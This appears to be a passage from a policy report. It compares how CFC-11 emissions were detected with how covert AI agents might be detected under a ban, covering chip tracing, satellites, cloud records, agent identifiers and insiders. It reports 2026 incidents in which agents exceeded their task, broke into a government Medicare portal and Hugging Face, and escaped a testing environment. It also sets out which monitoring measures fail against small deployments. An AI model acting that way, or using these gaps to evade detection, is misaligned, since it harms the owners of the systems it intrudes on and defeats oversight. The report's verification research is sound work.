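At the July 2026 meeting, delegates heard about the growth in feedstock use but agreed to no new controls on it. They asked the experts estimating the Multilateral Fund's budget to test different assumptions about the cost of controlling HFC-23. The technical panel planned another report on HFC-23 for September, and NOAA scheduled the executive summary of the next scientific assessment for late 2026. The 2022 assessment therefore remains the latest full review of unexplained emissions.

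## What the CFC record offers for detecting covert AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools with little supervision. Governments could limit the risks from agents in much the same way as they dealt with CFCs. They would forbid or restrict autonomous agents that can take on almost any goal, but permit bounded AI services, which do a defined task on request and then stop. Whether such a ban could last depends on whether services are an affordable substitute and whether anyone could detect covert agents, which are run secretly in violation of the rules.

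The Stimson Center has drawn lessons for cyberspace from the Montreal Protocol, stressing common goals, incentives to comply and measuring outcomes. None of the research cited below applies the search for CFC-11 to AI agents, so the comparisons are this report's own inferences.

### Could services replace agents?

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service in his sense as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Language translation is one of his examples.

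Drexler reasons that people value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. No single task requires every ability, so developers can build different services for different tasks. The collection of services becomes general because AI can increasingly develop new ones. A customer with a new need can then order a new service, and gains little from a self-improving agent with every skill. Drexler concludes that the practical incentives for building such agents "appear surprisingly weak". He also thinks services are easier to make safe, since developers can test the components separately and have independent systems check each other's work.

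The main objection is that agents working alone save the cost of supervision. In an invented example, a job has 20 steps, and a worker who costs $60 an hour spends three minutes approving each one. Supervision costs $60 and computing costs $5, so the job costs $65. An agent that works alone and needs only a ten-minute check at the end costs $15 including computing, or 77 per cent less. At published prices, CFC-11 was only about 6 per cent cheaper than the main legal alternative, and many Chinese foam makers still bought it.

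Mistakes reduce the saving from leaving an agent unsupervised. If the agent makes one error in every 200 jobs, and each error costs $10,000, the expected loss is $50 a job and the saving disappears. Drexler holds that human oversight adds value rather than impeding work, and he may well be right where errors are expensive. But the operator of an agent does not always pay for its errors. If half the cost falls on other people, the agent still saves its operator $25 a job. CFC users were in a similar position, because the damage to the ozone layer affected everyone.

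Some buyers may also want an agent with an open-ended goal, which a bounded service doesn't provide. A person who wants more money, and doesn't care how a system earns it, has a use for such an agent. Drexler acknowledges that agents of this kind, which he calls "money-maximizers", present particularly difficult problems.

Four years later, in a follow-up to *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler wrote that his model "fits today's reality quite well", although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. Later events fit his view of the incentives less well. In 2026 OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company that runs agents on this scale evidently expects them to be valuable, though most may have had narrow tasks that Drexler would count as services.

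Services would therefore probably replace agents cheaply in some uses and expensively in others, as CFC substitutes did. They would do best where a task is short or a person has to check the result anyway. In long jobs with many small decisions, a ban would impose a continuing cost, and people would still be tempted to cheat. AI companies would also have less reason to support a ban than DuPont had, because DuPont expected to sell the replacements for CFCs. Without a ban, an AI company may be able to sell both services and agents based on the same model.

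### Where a ban would draw the line

A laboratory can distinguish CFC-11 from its substitutes because they are different molecules. Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe AI services and unsafe agents, and he counts agents with stable, bounded abilities among the services. A workable ban would have to define forbidden systems by checkable limits, such as how long a system may run, how much it may spend, which tools it may use and which actions need a person's approval.

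Limiting an agent's task would not be enough on its own. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent with the narrow task of researching public medical spending went beyond what OpenAI intended and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics.

Drexler also warns that linked services could together behave like an agent, and that advanced services would make open-ended agents easier to build. He expects someone to build them "unless actively prevented". Similarly, a factory that lawfully made CFC substitutes could have used its spare capacity to make CFC-11. Permitted services would also use the same chips, electricity and networks as forbidden agents and so could mask them, much as lawful emissions under the treaty's exemptions masked unlawful ones.

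### What a hidden agent might leave behind

| Trace | What it can show | Who can see it | Comparison with CFC-11 in air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Who owns enough hardware to run AI on a large scale | Chipmakers, dealers, customs | Closer to tracking a raw material, but a chip is not used up |
| Data-centre power and heat | Where a large facility stands | Utilities, satellite operators | Like a plume near a large factory, but small sites look like ordinary buildings |
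| Cloud providers' records | Who rented computing, when and how much | The provider, or an authority with access | More like a company's books than an air sample |
| Network behaviour | What someone did to a particular website or system | The site's owner, network operators | Like a spike at one station, but without a distinctive molecule |
| Agent identifiers | Which agents their operators have declared | Sites that ask for the identifier | Like an import licence, which smugglers don't apply for |
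| Reports by insiders | Who runs the agent and why | Colleagues, suppliers, customers | Can name the culprit, which air samples could not |

### Chip purchases

AI developers depend on specialised chips that few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. They think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. CFC-11 had no comparable bottleneck, because a small workshop could make it from widely used chemicals.

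The chips already sold are harder to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research institute, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips not yet linked to an owner, but that about a million would still be unaccounted for.

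Smuggling adds to this uncertainty. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

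The institute made this estimate in two ways. The first starts from court cases and news reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI combined the two results, which were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged diversion. In the larger, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, but in the indictment they explicitly state only that servers worth $510 million reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone elsewhere, and Epoch AI allows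 for the possibility that none reached China.

The undetected share is the largest source of doubt. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators find about 25 per cent of smuggled chips, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. If they had found 150,000 chips, for example, the true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.5 million at 10 per cent and about 190,000 at 80 per cent. The 25 per cent assumption draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, not on any count of smuggled chips.

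Other estimates are similar:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents (90 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) rounds its own figure to 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI based its dealer calculation on the same model, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker support than it looks.

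Trade records provide a better check. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Investigators looked for missing CFC cargo by comparing import and export records in the same way. China's figure for servers is higher, perhaps because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of the chips in them and importers there have little reason to conceal them. Goods that passed through a third country could explain some of the difference.

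C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still being smuggled into China. Nothing suggests that the buyers wanted them for covert agents, but the trade shows that a large share of a country's AI hardware can arrive outside official controls, even when few companies make the chips.

Counting chips also has a limit that counting raw materials does not, because chips can be reused. Carbon tetrachloride that a factory has turned into another product can no longer become CFC-11, but a chip that runs a translation service today can run an agent tomorrow. An inspector who knows where a chip is must therefore also find out what it is running.

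### Power and heat

AI chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten use a slightly lower figure, one megawatt for every thousand, and work out what an observer could see at each size:

| H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Cooling equipment | Other sites with similar demand |
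|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | 335–1,325 data centres, plus smelters and other factories |
| 1,000 | 1 | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial customers |

A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres but has the cooling of a much larger building, so it stands out in satellite images. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container and has nothing unusual on the outside.

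The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes mainly from one image classifier, a program that sorts satellite pictures. The program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined operator might be able to conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

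Satellites can help to find large secret data centres, as the station at Gosan found a large regional source of CFC-11. They are almost no help in finding an agent that runs on a few chips or inside a known data centre.

### Cloud providers' records

A covert operator can rent chips from a cloud company instead of owning them. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes computing that Chinese customers rent abroad, which American rules generally permit. For rented computing, the provider's records take the place of customs papers and can show who paid, how many chips the customer used and for how long. If the customer also uses the provider's own AI model, the provider may have a record of what the model did.

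Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Five would require reports on the use of computing power, but only two would require cloud companies to check who their customers are. These checks would link an account to a real person or company, which would help most after an agent had attracted attention.

The records are less useful for finding an agent that nobody suspects. An account that uses eight chips around the clock might belong to a hospital, a translation service or a covert agent. To tell them apart, the provider would have to examine what its customers were running, which most customers would have a legitimate reason to keep private. By contrast, CFC inspectors could open a cylinder and test the gas without learning anything else about its owner.

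### Network behaviour and agent identifiers

An agent that uses the internet leaves records on the systems it contacts. These records can show what it requested and when, and perhaps the address the requests came from. CFC-11's properties distinguish it from every other gas in a sample, but a web request does not prove that an agent sent it, because people and ordinary software make requests too.

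Even illegal access can go unnoticed. Australia's government did not discover the intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal until OpenAI reported it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. Once OpenAI had told officials what to look for, they could check its account against the portal's logs. In the CFC-11 case, by contrast, the first sign of a problem came from the air samples themselves.

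An agent identifier would make this easier. It is a credential that an agent presents to the systems it deals with, linking the agent to a registered operator. A website could refuse agents without one, or contact the operator if something went wrong. For example, if the agent at the Medicare portal had presented an identifier and staff had noticed the intrusion, they could have called OpenAI in June.

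Identifiers for agents would work roughly as licensing did for CFC shipments. Just as customs officers could seize gas because it had no licence, a regulator could act against an undeclared agent without proving that it had a harmful purpose.

The weakness is that a missing identifier proves nothing by itself. Every container needs a customs declaration, but most visits to a website come from people, who would have no agent identifier, so the site would still have to recognise that a visitor was an agent. The main verification proposals also largely omit identifiers. They do not appear in the policy categories that Koopmanschap and Barten compiled or in the six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). No one knows how many covert agents such a scheme would expose.

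### How long discovery took in 2026

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI attributed the intrusion to them on 20 July, nine days after it began. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that the agents had escaped a testing environment.

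The Medicare case took much longer. The agent gained access on 18 June, which was already 19 June in Australia. OpenAI found the activity in a review that began after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Information Age, which drew on documents that the government released in November, gives the later dates:

| Step | Dates | Days |
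|---|---|---|
| Access until OpenAI had recorded it internally | 18 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 55 |
| OpenAI's record until its email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 |
| Email until staff saw it | 10 to 11 September | about 1.5 |
| Staff seeing it until they confirmed the vulnerability | 11 to 15 September | 4 |

The government learned of the access 84 days after it happened, and OpenAI had known for at least a third of that time. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that government staff checked the inbox only once a day, which added a little more delay. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

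Both delays are short compared with the nearly five years between the first rise in CFC-11 emissions and the submission of the paper that reported it. But this comparison makes covert agents seem easier to detect than they are. OpenAI was examining its own agents, had records of what they had done, and told the victims. Nobody who ran a covert agent would do the same. The incidents also include only intrusions that somebody found, so they don't show how many others went unnoticed or how long detection typically takes.

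The Medicare case supports one lesson from the CFC-11 episode. Discovery was slow partly because nobody was looking, and one discovery led investigators to another. Even without a new way to detect agents, regular reviews of old records could shorten that delay, and a legal deadline for notifying victims could get them warned sooner after a discovery.

### Insiders and customers

Much of the most specific evidence about China's foam industry came from people rather than air samples. Baker and colleagues include three such sources among their six layers: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say that how well these work depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

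The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others:

| People who know | Chance of at least one report in a year |
|---|---|
| 500 | more than 99.9% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 5 | 10% |

A company that trained a large model in secret would need many engineers, builders and suppliers, while a covert agent might need only a few people. For this reason, Baker and colleagues conclude that methods based on personnel are unlikely to be robust against small deployments.

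An operator's customers could reveal more than its staff. Undercover investigators learned about CFC-11 because sellers had to tell buyers what they offered. Epoch AI similarly argues that journalists can find dealers in smuggled chips, who want clients, more easily than a company that imports chips for itself. An operator who sold the use of covert agents would also have to find customers, and investigators could pose as buyers. But an operator who ran an agent only for private use would have no customers. CFC-11 producers didn't have that option, because the gas was worth money only if they could sell it or make foam with it.

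### No shared atmosphere

Each of the six traces shows only part of the activity, and no single measurement captures the total. Atmospheric measurements reflected total CFC-11 emissions, so researchers could learn that someone was emitting too much before they knew whom to suspect.

The total number of chips is the closest thing AI has to such a measurement. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* added up sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and news coverage, and put world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. This is a count of what companies have sold, like the production figures countries report to UNEP. It sets an upper limit on how much AI could be running but cannot show what the chips are doing.

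An investigator could subtract the computing that lawful users declare from the total, as was done to reveal the excess CFC-11, but the errors would be much larger than the amount covert agents use. An error of only 1 per cent in the declarations for the 15.7 million chips with known owners would equal 157,000 chips. If a covert agent needed eight chips, an invented but plausible number, that error could hide almost 20,000 agents. Lawful use of AI can also rise quickly for ordinary reasons, so there is no declining baseline like the one for CFC-11.

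Computation also leaves no lasting residue like the CFC-11 that stays in the air. If nobody logged what an agent did, or the logs are gone, there is no comparable record to examine.

Satellites can detect a much smaller share of the world's chips than air measurements can detect of global CFC-11 emissions. A data centre with 10,000 chips holds only 0.05 per cent of the world's stock, while the uncertainty in the 2018 emissions estimate was 5 gigagrams a year, or about 7 per cent of the global total. But damage to the ozone layer depends on the tonnage emitted, so a source too small for the monitoring network to detect does correspondingly little harm. The damage an agent can do does not depend on its hardware in the same way, and a single agent was enough to get into the Medicare portal.

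### Running an agent and training a model

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns training new models, which takes far more hardware than running one agent. Baker and colleagues study only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Training a model on 5,000 chips for 90 days, for example, would use 450,000 chip-days. Running an agent on eight chips for a year would use 2,920, or about 150 times less.

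A ban on agents could still use controls on training, because they limit which models a covert operator can use. But a model needs to be trained only once, and anyone with a copy can keep running it. Closing every training site would leave those copies in use, much as closing every CFC factory would leave the bank of existing CFCs. The difference is that the bank shrinks as it leaks, while people can make more copies of a model.

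The amount of hardware needed for dangerous AI capabilities is also likely to fall. A tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987, so the parties never had to revise what counted as a dangerous quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power that dangerous capabilities require, and better hardware to fit more computing power into smaller sites. One of the eight proposals they reviewed would already monitor clusters with the capacity of 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites can reliably find.

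Baker and colleagues think two of their six layers might work even for small deployments. Security features built into AI chips could record what each chip runs, and monitoring devices on the chip's network connections could check that record against what the owner declared. A regulator would then see how each chip is used instead of inferring it from outside. Power meters would not be precise enough, because a small deployment's power use could fall within their margin of error.

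Neither layer is ready. The chip features could require replacing existing hardware, and the strongest network monitors need redesigned equipment around the chips. Researchers have yet to build or stress-test many of these devices. The devices would also have to cover nearly every suitable chip, including the million or so that nobody can trace. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, and whether those cards could run the forbidden agents would depend on which agents the ban covered.

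Monitoring of this kind would also intrude much more on lawful activity than air sampling did. The stations that detected CFC-11 collected no information about anyone who obeyed the treaty, but a system that looked for small covert agents would have to observe millions of chips, nearly all of them in lawful use. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate safeguards could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They count the exclusion of small-scale computing as a possible advantage because it limits government overreach, but a government that wanted to find every covert agent would have to monitor small-scale computing too.
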